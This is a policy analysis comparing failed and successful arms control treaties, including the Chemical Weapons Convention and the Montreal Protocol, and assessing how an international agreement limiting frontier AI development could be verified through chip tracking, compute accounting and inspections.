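The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons shows the problem with negotiating a ban without the states that have the weapons. Frustrated by decades of slow disarmament, 123 states voted in the UN General Assembly to start negotiations, which finished within a year. Only the Netherlands voted against the text. But the nuclear-armed states stayed away from the talks and none has joined, so the treaty has not eliminated any warheads. Its supporters say it strengthens the norm against nuclear weapons,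 which is possible but hard to measure.

Stigma would also have less force against frontier AI than it had against mines. Campaigners against mines could introduce diplomats to people who had lost their legs, and generals could usually replace mines with other weapons. Campaigners could not yet point to victims of many of the gravest harms people fear from frontier AI. Stigma might work better against particular uses that most people find repellent than against the models themselves.

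Unlike the landmine campaign, a coalition of willing states could put economic pressure on non-members if its members controlled large markets or essential supplies. Companies need customers, and the chip industry depends on equipment from a few countries, including the Netherlands. Governments that applied this pressure would risk retaliation.

The failure of 2011 also suggests a risk that states that have joined a strict treaty may refuse a weaker one that the major powers would sign. Refusing was defensible for cluster munitions because the strict treaty had already removed large stockpiles. But for frontier AI, a modest agreement that included the United States and China could be worth more than a strict one without them.

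## What the failures have in common, tested against treaties that worked

The failures share several obstacles, such as weak inspections and vetoes. But a shared obstacle explains failure only if successful agreements avoided or overcame it. Two treaties that largely achieved their aims provide a test. The Chemical Weapons Convention put inspectors into an industry that can make both medicines and poison gas, and the Montreal Protocol nearly ended the production of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

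### Eight mechanisms in seven cases

In the table, a decisive mechanism would probably have caused the failure on its own. A contributing mechanism made the failure more likely or more serious, and an absent one played no important part.

These efforts failed in different ways. Governments never agreed on the Baruch Plan. They did agree to naval and nuclear limits, but those limits ended. The ban on biological weapons did not stop the Soviet programme and still has no inspectors. Cyber norms have not prevented the operations they discourage, and the talks on autonomous weapons have produced no treaty. The major powers have not joined the bans on mines and cluster munitions, and some members have left.

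| Mechanism | Baruch Plan | Naval limits | Nuclear limits | Biological ban | Cyber norms | Autonomous weapons | Mines and cluster munitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verification gap | Decisive | Absent | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Absent |
| Sequencing problem | Decisive | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Consensus veto | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing |
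| Forum shopping | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Contributing |
| Disputed definitions | Absent | Absent | Contributing | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Absent |
| Displacement | Absent | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Weak response to violation or exit | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Contributing | Decisive | Absent | Contributing |
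| Domestic politics | Contributing | Decisive | Contributing | Contributing | Absent | Absent | Absent |

Some of these marks can be disputed. Japan and Italy understated the weight of their cruisers, but no government left the naval treaties over it, so the verification gap does not explain why the limits ended. Japanese politics explains more of it. A nationalist shot Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi in November 1930, soon after his government ratified the London treaty, and young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Tsuyoshi Inukai, in 1932. A government less afraid of its own navy might have accepted a new ratio.

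For cyber norms, weak punishment matters more than the verification gap because governments now often identify the attacker but do little in response. Forum shopping counts as absent there, even though two rival groups met, because both produced agreed reports. Disputed definitions count as absent for biological weapons because governments accept the treaty's test of purpose. They struggle to apply it, but that is part of the verification gap.

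The consensus rule is the decisive cause of the failure on autonomous weapons only if failure means the lack of any treaty. If failure means that Russia and the United States accept no limits, the rule is only a contributing cause.

No mechanism was decisive for the nuclear limits or the bans on mines and cluster munitions. Governments left those agreements mainly because their aims or fears had changed, rather than because the agreements were defective.

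### How the successful treaties compare

Both successful treaties faced most of the same mechanisms. In the next table, "remained" means that the problem persisted without defeating the treaty.

| Mechanism | Chemical Weapons Convention | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Verification gap | Partly overcome | Partly overcome |
| Sequencing problem | Overcome | Overcome |
| Consensus veto | Overcome | Overcome |
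| Forum shopping | Absent | Absent |
| Disputed definitions | Overcome | Absent |
| Displacement | Remained | Overcome |
| Weak response to violation or exit | Remained | Largely overcome |
| Domestic politics | Overcome | Overcome |

Weak punishment contributed to most of the failures, but it also remained a problem for the chemical weapons ban, so it cannot by itself explain why some agreements failed and others worked.

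### Chemical weapons: inspecting a dual-use industry

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and entered into force in 1997. It bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Like the biological ban, it defines what is prohibited by its purpose, because many weapon ingredients also have ordinary uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in ink but can also be made into mustard gas.

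The negotiators added three lists of chemicals, based on how dangerous they are and how widely they are used for civilian purposes, each with its own reporting and inspection rules. At a plant covered by these rules, inspectors can check the owner's declaration against records and equipment, which is easier than judging intentions.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends the inspectors. Most visits are routine. Britain received six in 2023, mainly at industrial sites, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2023 on the operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. Diplomat Magazine (2015) reported that the OPCW had completed 3,000 industry inspections worldwide by August 2015.

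A member can also demand a challenge inspection of a suspected site in another country. As Wasil and colleagues explain, the OPCW can launch one within 12 hours of giving notice, and the accused government has no right to refuse. Stopping it would take the votes of three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member executive council. But no government has ever requested one, so the treaty's strongest tool is untested. The transparency-security trade-off also remains, because an American law of 1998 lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds.

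The negotiators solved the sequencing problem with a shared timetable, so no country had to destroy all its chemical weapons while another kept its whole stockpile. Owners had to destroy 1% of their stockpiles within three years of the treaty taking effect, 20% within five, 45% within seven and all of them within ten.

The United States and Russia both missed even the extended deadline of 2012 but eventually finished destroying their declared chemical weapons. NACWC, the Indian authority that implements the convention, puts the total destroyed at 72,304 tonnes, declared by eight countries. A plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared weapon, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, on 7 July 2023. The treaty had 193 parties at the end of that year. Jakob's *Chemical weapon control and disarmament* lists the four UN members outside it as Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan.

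American chemical companies helped design the inspections for the Chemical Weapons Convention and then lobbied the Senate to approve it. They stood to lose trade if the United States stayed out, because the treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that haven't joined. The 2001 draft protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention gave drug companies no comparable commercial reason to accept site visits.

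Timing also helped. Congress had ordered the destruction of older American chemical weapons in 1985, and the Soviet government accepted the idea of mandatory inspections in 1987. Both countries were giving up weapons they no longer valued highly. Good design made the ban easier to check, but the same design would probably have failed in 1971, when Moscow still refused foreign inspectors.

### Syria and the limits of inspection

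Syria joined the convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus led the United States to threaten air strikes. It gave up a declared stockpile of about 1,300 tonnes but kept some weapons and continued to use poison gas. Some later attacks used chlorine, a common industrial chemical that the treaty bans as a weapon but does not include on its lists. This was a form of displacement, since the government could obtain chlorine without a declared weapons plant.

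OPCW investigators established that Syrian forces had carried out several chemical attacks, so the verification system exposed the violation, but the response was weak. In 2021 members suspended Syria's voting rights, a penalty they had never imposed before.

Only a change of government brought real progress. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, and the new authorities opened undeclared sites to inspectors. In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical bombs and rockets. Its executive council restored Syria's voting rights on 9 July and approved plans to destroy some of the weapons at a site north of Damascus, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026).

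Syria is only one of the treaty's 193 members, and the United States and Russia did destroy their large stockpiles. But Syria's conduct shows how much the treaty depends on governments that have already decided to comply. Accusations against a stronger country are even harder to pursue. Wasil and colleagues report that the United States accused Russian forces of using chemical weapons in Ukraine, and that in 2024 the OPCW considered the evidence too weak to act on.

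### Ozone: making it costly to stay outside

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet radiation. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans. Rich countries first agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999, and in 1992 they agreed to phase them out almost entirely by 1996. The world has since phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances, according to *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org.

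Substitutes made it affordable to restrict CFCs. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, said in 1986 that it could develop alternatives within about five years if regulation created a market for them. A company with a substitute to sell had reason to want its older product banned everywhere, including where its competitors operated. Producers that had resisted limits therefore came to support them.

The protocol also made it expensive to stay out. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect, and restrictions on exports and on products such as refrigerators followed. As more countries joined, those outside lost more customers. Countries that stay out of the landmine treaty don't lose a comparable market.

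China and India still had little reason to pay for new factories to solve a problem that richer countries had largely caused. In 1990 the members created a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the extra costs of conversion. Developing countries also got about ten more years to make the main cuts. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

Members can vote by a two-thirds majority to tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, provided majorities of both developed and developing countries agree. The new limits bind all members, including those who voted against them. In practice members have sought consensus, but a single objector knows the others can proceed without it.

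When Russia missed the 1996 deadline to stop making CFCs, the other members tied financial help to a plan for ending production. Donors then paid to close the Russian factories, and production stopped in 2000. Punishment alone would have been less useful because the government had little money for the change.

The protocol has no international inspectors, and governments report their own figures. But the chemicals collect in the atmosphere, where anyone can measure them. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising for several years, and later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after the Chinese authorities cracked down. Outsiders found the violation without entering a factory, so there was no trade-off between inspection and military secrecy.

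Displacement was a problem too, because many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which spare the ozone layer but warm the climate. In 2016 members agreed to extend the treaty to reduce those as well, which they could do because they still wanted it to work.

The ozone treaty is a limited guide to weapons agreements, because a country that cheats on CFCs gets cheaper foam or refrigerators, while one that hides nuclear weapons may be able to threaten its neighbours. Ozone negotiators could pay for cooperation because no government feared that another would fake compliance and endanger its survival.

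### Two more stalls under a consensus rule

The Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, a negotiating body of 65 states, needs consensus even to adopt its yearly programme of work. It has produced no treaty since the 1990s. Since 2009, Pakistan has blocked talks on a ban on producing material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan says India has a larger stockpile and argues that a ban would lock in that advantage. Other members have tied progress on the ban to talks on nuclear disarmament or weapons in space.

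The consensus rule alone cannot explain the Conference on Disarmament's later failures, because the Conference completed the Chemical Weapons Convention under the same rule in 1992. It did admit more than twenty new members in the late 1990s, which gave more states a veto. But Pakistan, whose objection has mattered most on weapons material, was already a member.

Supporters of a treaty can go around an objector at the Conference, but the objector can still block the treaty if its ratification is required. In 1996 India blocked a treaty banning nuclear tests at the Conference in Geneva. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. However, the treaty cannot take effect until 44 named states ratify it, including India, which has not signed.

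The Wassenaar Arrangement gives a different result. Since 1996 its members, now 42 states, have coordinated their export controls on conventional weapons and dual-use technology. They agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each government decides what to license. The arrangement, which includes Russia, replaced a stricter Cold War body directed against the Soviet bloc.

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used the consensus rule to obstruct updates to the lists. Wasil and colleagues note that the arrangement has no procedure for expelling a member. Some members have responded by coordinating controls among themselves. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and some chipmaking equipment, with exemptions for countries that had adopted similar controls.

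The consensus rule is a real cause of the trouble at Wassenaar because the other members can restrict their own exports, including exports to Russia, without Russia's help. But outvoting Pakistan on a ban on producing nuclear material would achieve much less if Pakistan is one of the countries whose production the ban is meant to stop.

### What 224 studies found about treaties

Case studies can mislead if the chosen cases are unusual. In 2022 Steven Hoffman, an international lawyer at York University in Canada, and his colleagues published a much broader review of whether treaties achieve their aims. As he describes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, the team searched 11 databases and found 224 quantitative studies among 24,096 records. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to combine their results statistically. The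 team analysed 53 treaties, according to an interview with his colleague Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*

Only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. The team found no significant benefit from treaties on security, human rights, humanitarian matters, the environment or the sea. Outside trade and finance, the only design feature associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, meaning that a court, committee or other authority could impose a specific penalty. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency were not associated with better results.

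Negotiations among fewer countries also tended to produce more effective treaties. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that large groups working by consensus may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. This fits the history of cyber norms and autonomous weapons. But small groups may also succeed because their members already agree.

The finding on transparency may only seem to conflict with the contrast between the inspected chemical ban and the uninspected biological one. Transparency is a broad category, which can hide the large difference between a government's report on its own human rights record and a foreign inspector's visit to a factory. The category of penalties can hide similar differences. Losing a vote did little to change Assad's conduct, while trade restrictions gave countries a strong reason to join the Montreal Protocol.

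The review provides less evidence about security treaties than its headline result suggests. It included only treaties among more than two countries, so it left out the ABM Treaty, the INF Treaty and New START. A finding of no significant effect may also mean that researchers had too little data to detect one. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge that many treaties lack rigorous studies.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons, illustrates the problem. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes 13 quantitative studies with differing results. More than 190 countries have joined, so researchers have few non-members to compare them with. India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out partly because they wanted to keep the nuclear option open, so they would probably have differed from the members even without the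 treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* points out that only North Korea has withdrawn, which is encouraging but does not show how many members would have built a bomb without the treaty.

In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), the political scientist Jana von Stein asked whether countries complied with an International Monetary Fund commitment on currency restrictions because they had made it or because of the conditions that led them to make it. A reply, *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), disputes her statistics and argues that a treaty can both attract countries already inclined to comply and hold them to their promise when compliance becomes inconvenient.

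The same uncertainty affects the finding on enforcement. Governments may accept penalties mainly when they already expect to comply. If so, adding penalties to an unpopular weapons treaty might reduce its membership instead of improving behaviour. Trade treaties also have an advantage that is hard to copy. *Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* explains that their members exchange benefits, which gives each a direct interest in the others' compliance. A country can respond to a broken trade promise with a tariff, but the equivalent response to a broken arms treaty may be to rearm.

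### Causes and symptoms

One way to separate causes from symptoms is to imagine repairing a mechanism and ask whether the governments that refused limits would then accept them. By this test, forum shopping is mostly a symptom. Governments look for another forum because they disagree, and the new forum can produce a treaty without changing the minds of those who stay away. Many vetoes are symptoms too. If the Conference on Disarmament abolished its consensus rule, Pakistan would still have the same reason to keep producing nuclear material.

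The verification gap is more plausibly a cause. Two governments may both prefer mutual limits to an arms race and still refuse them because neither can check the other safely. Better monitoring can make an agreement possible without changing what either wants, as satellites did for missile limits in 1972. Sequencing can also be a cause, and staged destruction helped to solve that problem for chemical weapons. Neither remedy would help if one government intended to have the weapon regardless of the other's choice, as Stalin probably did in 1946.

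But procedure can also affect interests. The Montreal Protocol's trade rules and payments changed what governments stood to gain by joining. Even forum shopping can shift a government's position. Norway's separate talks on cluster munitions prompted the United States to support a weaker agreement.

Explaining every failure by a conflict of interest is also risky, because one can always infer the conflict from the failure itself. The explanation needs separate evidence. For Pakistan, that evidence includes its continued production of nuclear material. For Russia in the autonomous weapons talks, it includes reports that its delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations. The American position in those talks is harder to judge, because the United States accepted some common language.

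## Whether an AI agreement could be verified

How well an AI agreement could be verified depends on its rules. Inspectors could start counting the chips in known data centres now, but nobody has a reliable way to check a limit on military software. Most methods for checking rules of intermediate difficulty still need years of development, and some would expose company and military secrets.

### When a safe level of monitoring exists

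Coe and Vaynman model the transparency-security trade-off with two countries. One could arm in secret, and the other wants to prevent that. Without a deal, the first country arms, and the second may respond by arming too or by attacking. A deal would save both countries the expense of arming or fighting, but it has to meet two conditions.

Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating. In slightly simplified notation:

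δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − P) − k

Here τ is the chance that monitoring detects a secret programme in a given period, λ is the chance that the programme succeeds in that period, and k is the programme's cost. S is the joint value the deal saves. W is what the inspected country could expect once it had the weapon, and P is what it could expect if the other country caught and punished it. The discount factor δ is below 1 because both countries value the future less than the present. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

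Monitoring must also be safe for the inspected country:

1 + δA(τ) + δ[λW + (1 − λ)V] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

A(τ) is what the inspecting country could expect from a war or an arms race after learning what monitoring at level τ reveals. V is what the inspected country could expect without a deal. The left side is the total the two countries could get by walking out, and the right side is the total they have to share. If the left side is larger, no division can keep both countries in the deal.

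Some invented numbers show how this works. Let δ be 0.9, so the two countries have 10 to share. An arms race would leave the inspecting country with 6 and the inspected country with 2, and would waste the other 2. A secret programme costs 0.1 per period, has a 20% chance of success in each, and would raise the inspected country's prospects from 2 to 7. Satellites and spies detect it 10% of the time. Inspections raise that rate, but if the deal breaks down, what the inspectors learned shifts an amount g from the inspected country to the other. The two conditions become:

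0.9(0.2 + 0.8τ) × 2 ≥ 0.18(5 + g) − 0.1

9 + 0.9g ≤ 10

Suppose g = 2(τ − 0.1). If inspections detect cheating half the time, g is 0.8. Both conditions then hold (1.08 > 0.944 and 9.72 < 10), so a deal is possible. Now suppose the same inspections give away twice as much, so that g = 4(τ − 0.1). Both conditions fail at the same detection rate. Weaker inspections would be safe but would not deter cheating.

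| What inspections give away | Lowest detection rate that deters cheating | Highest detection rate that is safe | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 100% | Yes |
| g = 2(τ − 0.1) | 37% | 66% | Yes, between 37% and 66% |
| g = 4(τ − 0.1) | 51% | 38% | No |

The top row shows the case where monitoring reveals only whether a country is cheating. Coe and Vaynman find, surprisingly, that a deal is then always possible, however great the temptation to cheat. This is why designers of AI verification put so much effort into methods that would confirm compliance without revealing anything else.

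The model leaves out some difficulties that matter for AI. Its monitoring can miss a violation but never raises a false alarm, and both countries know everything in the model except whether the other is arming. Real governments disagree about how valuable AI will be and who would win a race. A commentary in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, points out that some nuclear agreements rested partly on acceptance of parity. A race that might give the winner a lasting monopoly may offer no comparable reason for restraint. A government that expects to win such a race with little sacrifice will see little to gain from a deal, even with perfect verification.

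### Which technologies are hardest to control

Vaynman and Volpe studied why the trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others by classifying 24 military technologies by distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, which depends on its physical form, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armies and the civilian economy use a technology. If it is used widely, inspectors are likely to see many unrelated secrets.

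| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Long-range missiles since 1970: few obstacles to a deal | Warships and aircraft: deals that rely on intelligence or restricted inspections |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Nuclear technology: deals with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones and satellites since the 1970s: almost no deals |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right corner the "dead zone". Satellites moved into it as they developed. In the 1960s American intelligence was confident it could recognise a Soviet weapon in orbit. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and the American and Soviet militaries both relied on satellites for many tasks. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989, though the two governments reached agreements on missiles during those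 years.

Nuclear inspections were easier to accept because they exposed less. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they did not expect reactor inspections to reveal much about the country's tanks or aircraft.

Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because the signs of military use are hidden in code and armies will use AI in many other systems. They suggest that governments regulate behaviour instead, but a state could then respond only after the harm was done.

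That forecast is convincing for military software but less so for AI as a whole. Vaynman and Volpe left components such as microprocessors out of their study, so it does not test whether governments could control AI through its chips. They say most of the technologies they excluded would have counted as widely used and hard to distinguish. But the chips that train the largest models are more specialised than ordinary processors, and American export controls already specifically target them.

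### Locating chips

A rule requiring countries to declare their AI chips would be the easiest to check, and limits on training would depend on it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a low-tech and a high-tech method for checking these declarations.

In the low-tech method, governments declare their data centres, inspectors count the chips, and cameras then monitor whether any are removed. New chips are registered at the factory. Governments could begin immediately if they agreed to admit inspectors.

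The high-tech method would have chips report their own locations. Servers in several countries would each send a chip a message, and the chip would sign its replies with a secret key. A fast reply would mean the chip was close to the server, because signals take time to travel. This would reveal only a rough location, and no inspector would have to enter the building. But anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, so chips would probably need stronger protection against tampering.

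The trade-off is fairly mild here, because an inspector can count chips without learning much about what they are used for. Military data centres are an exception, since a government may want to hide even their existence.

### Capping training runs

A cap would limit the compute (chips and computing capacity) that a developer could use to train one model. Scher and Thiergart propose to locate the chips, exclude sites too small to matter, and then check the rest by compute accounting, which works much like a financial audit:

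1. The operator of a data centre keeps a log of every job and the chip-hours it used.
2. Inspectors pick parts of the log at random.
3. A separate data centre that both governments trust repeats those parts and checks that the results match.
4. Inspectors subtract the verified work from the total that the chips could have done. If too little remains for a forbidden training run, the site passes.

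Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which can provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors verify 6.9 million of them, 300,000 remain unexplained. That is too few for a forbidden run that needs 5 million, but 17 such sites together would have enough, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained chip-hours across a whole country.

Sampling reduces the work of inspection. If 1% of the log is false and repeating a false entry always exposes it, inspectors who repeat 300 randomly chosen parts have about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, lists detecting code and data designed to fool such checks as an unsolved problem. The trusted data centre is another obstacle, because it would handle some of the most valuable code in the world.

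Limiting the connections between chips could let inspectors check compliance without seeing any code. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while a chatbot's answers contain very little. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could still answer users efficiently but could not efficiently join a large training run. They think engineers could probably build these groups with minor changes to existing technology, although inspectors would need physical access to check that nobody had added a cable.

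### Checking how data centres are used

A government might also want to know what a data centre is doing from day to day, such as whether it is running a model that has not passed a safety test. Baker and colleagues consider three technical ways to find out.

Security features inside the chips could record what the chips do, in a form that others could analyse confidentially. This would provide the most complete information. But a government would have to trust chips that its rival, or its rival's suppliers, might have designed with a hidden flaw, and operators might have to replace insecure chips.

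Network taps would copy the data that passes between chips and compare it with the declared work. Both governments could examine the taps before installation. Engineers could add some versions to existing data centres, but the strongest would need new hardware next to the chips.

Power meters and similar sensors would reveal less, because they could show how heavily the chips were being used but not what for. An operator could use spare capacity for something else and claim that a permitted job had run inefficiently. Inspectors would therefore need a good estimate of how much power and time each job should take. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone could identify a job if a government was trying to disguise it.

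The devices are meant to avoid the trade-off by examining the secrets and reporting only whether the operator has complied. This works only if neither government can tamper with them or use them to spy. Baker and colleagues warn that verification equipment could leak information or concentrate power, especially if it could also shut chips down. They suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown.

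### Confirming evaluation results

Governments may agree that developers must test models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. Checking compliance involves confirming that the developer tested the right model, that neither side stole anything during the test, and that the test measures what it should.

Existing technology can help with the first two. Some Nvidia chips have a protected area that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. A developer could load its model there, and the other government could load its test questions. Each would see the score but not the other's material. The protected area could also confirm that the tested model was the one the developer later released. Scher and Thiergart expected basic versions to be available soon but thought existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded government.

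The AI company Anthropic has developed another way to identify a model. Its *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a company commits to a particular model and then attaches to each answer a mathematical proof that the model produced it. Anthropic's researchers suggest that such proofs could help governments verify rules on the pace of AI development. But the proofs still have a high overhead, of 70 to 95 times, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026).

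Neither tool can make a poor test informative. Scher and Thiergart say the science of evaluations is still in its early stages, so governments could be certain which model was tested and still not know whether that model was dangerous.

### Limiting military software

Limits on military software are the hardest to check. Fujimoto and Benz contrast them with the 1987 ban on intermediate-range missiles. The banned Soviet SS-20 looked the same from the outside as the permitted SS-25, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off. Inspectors have no comparable test for AI models.

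Source code is as sensitive here as it is for autonomous weapons. Widespread use makes verification harder still, because a language model that drafts supply orders may also help to select targets. Vaynman and Volpe's advice to regulate behaviour seems right for this kind of AI. Fujimoto and Benz mention confidence-building measures, which use openness and cooperation to reduce risk without setting limits.

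### Whistleblowers, interviews and spies

Training a large model takes many skilled people, and any of them might report a violation. Baker and colleagues propose protected channels for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. These methods need no new technology, and governments already have experience with them.

Whether whistleblowers expose a violation depends on how many people know about it and how loyal those people are. Biopreparat was a large organisation, yet it kept the Soviet biological weapons programme hidden for 16 years before a defector exposed it. AI researchers in an open society might talk sooner, but a government that planned to cheat could choose a small, loyal team and threaten its members' families.

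Baker and colleagues list six layers of verification, which they describe as largely independent: chip features, network taps, sensors, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence. Independence is plausible for the technical methods, but a government that could frighten whistleblowers could probably frighten interviewees too, so those two layers might fail together.

### What is ready

| Method | Main requirement | Readiness |
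|---|---|---|
| Counting chips and installing cameras | Access to data centres | Usable immediately |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Legal protection and trained staff | Usable with little preparation |
| Slow connections between groups of chips | Physical access and monitoring | Probably needs only minor changes to existing technology |
| Tests in a protected part of a chip | Chips that can resist attack by a government | Basic versions expected soon in 2024, but perhaps not secure enough |
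| Secure processor attached to each chip | Design, testing and installation | Less than two years to design and test one version |
| Chips that report their location | Stronger protection for secret keys | Needs further development |
| Network taps, power sensors and repeated work | Trusted data centres and better analysis | Needs substantial research |

The times are estimates by Scher and Thiergart, who say the vast majority of the methods they studied need years of research and development. Baker and colleagues likewise expect that governments could get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research has made substantial progress. Governments that wanted a treaty next year would therefore have to rely mostly on visits, cameras and people. Scher and Thiergart still think many agreements could be verified at short notice, because inspectors with more access need less technology,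 but more access makes the trade-off worse.

### How a government might cheat

The most obvious way to cheat is to build a hidden data centre. Scher and Thiergart would track chips instead of searching for buildings, because only a few companies can make the chips and covert sites may be hard to find. This should work fairly well for new chips, but less well for chips sold before the register began, or for a country that makes its own chips and could set some aside at the factory. Developers are also learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a cheater might need only several groups of about 5,000 chips. Satellite images can help, but Baker and colleagues treat them as a supplement.

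Algorithmic progress is a more serious problem, because it weakens a cap even if nobody cheats. If better methods halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a developer could reach that ability with an eighth of the compute after three years. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap and inspecting smaller sites. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to work that occupies thousands of chips for months, partly to avoid intruding on smaller users. If dangerous models came to need only a few hundred chips, the proposals would no longer cover them.

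Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training run by training it further on narrower tasks or letting it use more computing time on each answer. A cap on the main run would not limit either. Scher and Thiergart acknowledge that agreements may eventually have to cover these later stages. To monitor every use of a model, inspectors would have to know where every copy was, so Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside a few secure data centres and watching those closely.

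Controls on a model's use become mostly unverifiable once someone has stolen its weights or the developer has released them to the public, because no inspector can find all the copies. A treaty would therefore have to apply before release. Verification would still be worthwhile despite open weights, because a cap on training would slow the arrival of more capable models.

Verification could therefore work best for a limited promise, such as a temporary cap on the largest training runs. How much time the cap gained would depend on how quickly algorithms improved.

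### The redacted evidence on Anthropic

An assessment in 2026 illustrates the trade-off. METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at the company between August and October, did about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing and test scores, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

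METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Readers could not check most of the reasoning. According to the report, Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep out confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the missing parts include the analysis of what might slow further progress.

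As the model would predict, Anthropic's reason is that the best evidence of how fast a company is moving also shows how to move faster. The company solved part of the problem by showing METR the evidence and the public only the conclusions. In return, METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it.

Private access revealed more than the public statement did. In August Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. After reading that version, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk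 Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because Anthropic invited METR in, was protecting commercial secrets more than military ones, and was not trying to prove that it had kept to a limit. A rival government would be much harder to satisfy. China would be unlikely to accept a report from an American non-profit if the inspected company had edited it, and the United States would not accept the equivalent from China. They would need inspectors or devices that both had approved, as under New START, which dealt with a similar problem by letting inspectors count warheads under covers.

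METR was unsure even with full access. It said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up was closer to 1.3 or 3, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A treaty limiting the pace of AI progress would therefore be hard to verify even without redactions. Inspectors could check a limit on chip-hours with far less room for argument.

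## How AI talks have gone so far

Governments have discussed AI in at least six international settings since 2023. None of these discussions has become a negotiation over limits on frontier AI, so nobody has had to use the verification methods described above. Most of the results are declarations that each government may sign or ignore. The United States and China have also dealt with each other directly, agreeing in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for reporting incidents. After another summit in November, an American official said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

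### The forums and who stayed out

| Forum | Who takes part | How it adopts a text | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits: Bletchley (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025), New Delhi (2026) | Governments, companies and researchers invited by the host | Each government decides whether to sign | Non-binding declarations, and safety promises from companies |
| UN scientific panel on AI | 40 experts appointed by the General Assembly | The experts write their own report | A yearly summary of evidence, without policy instructions |
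| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | All UN members, with companies and civil society | The co-chairs summarise the discussion | A yearly meeting |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | The Council's 46 members, the EU and 11 other states negotiated it | Binds only states that ratify | A treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
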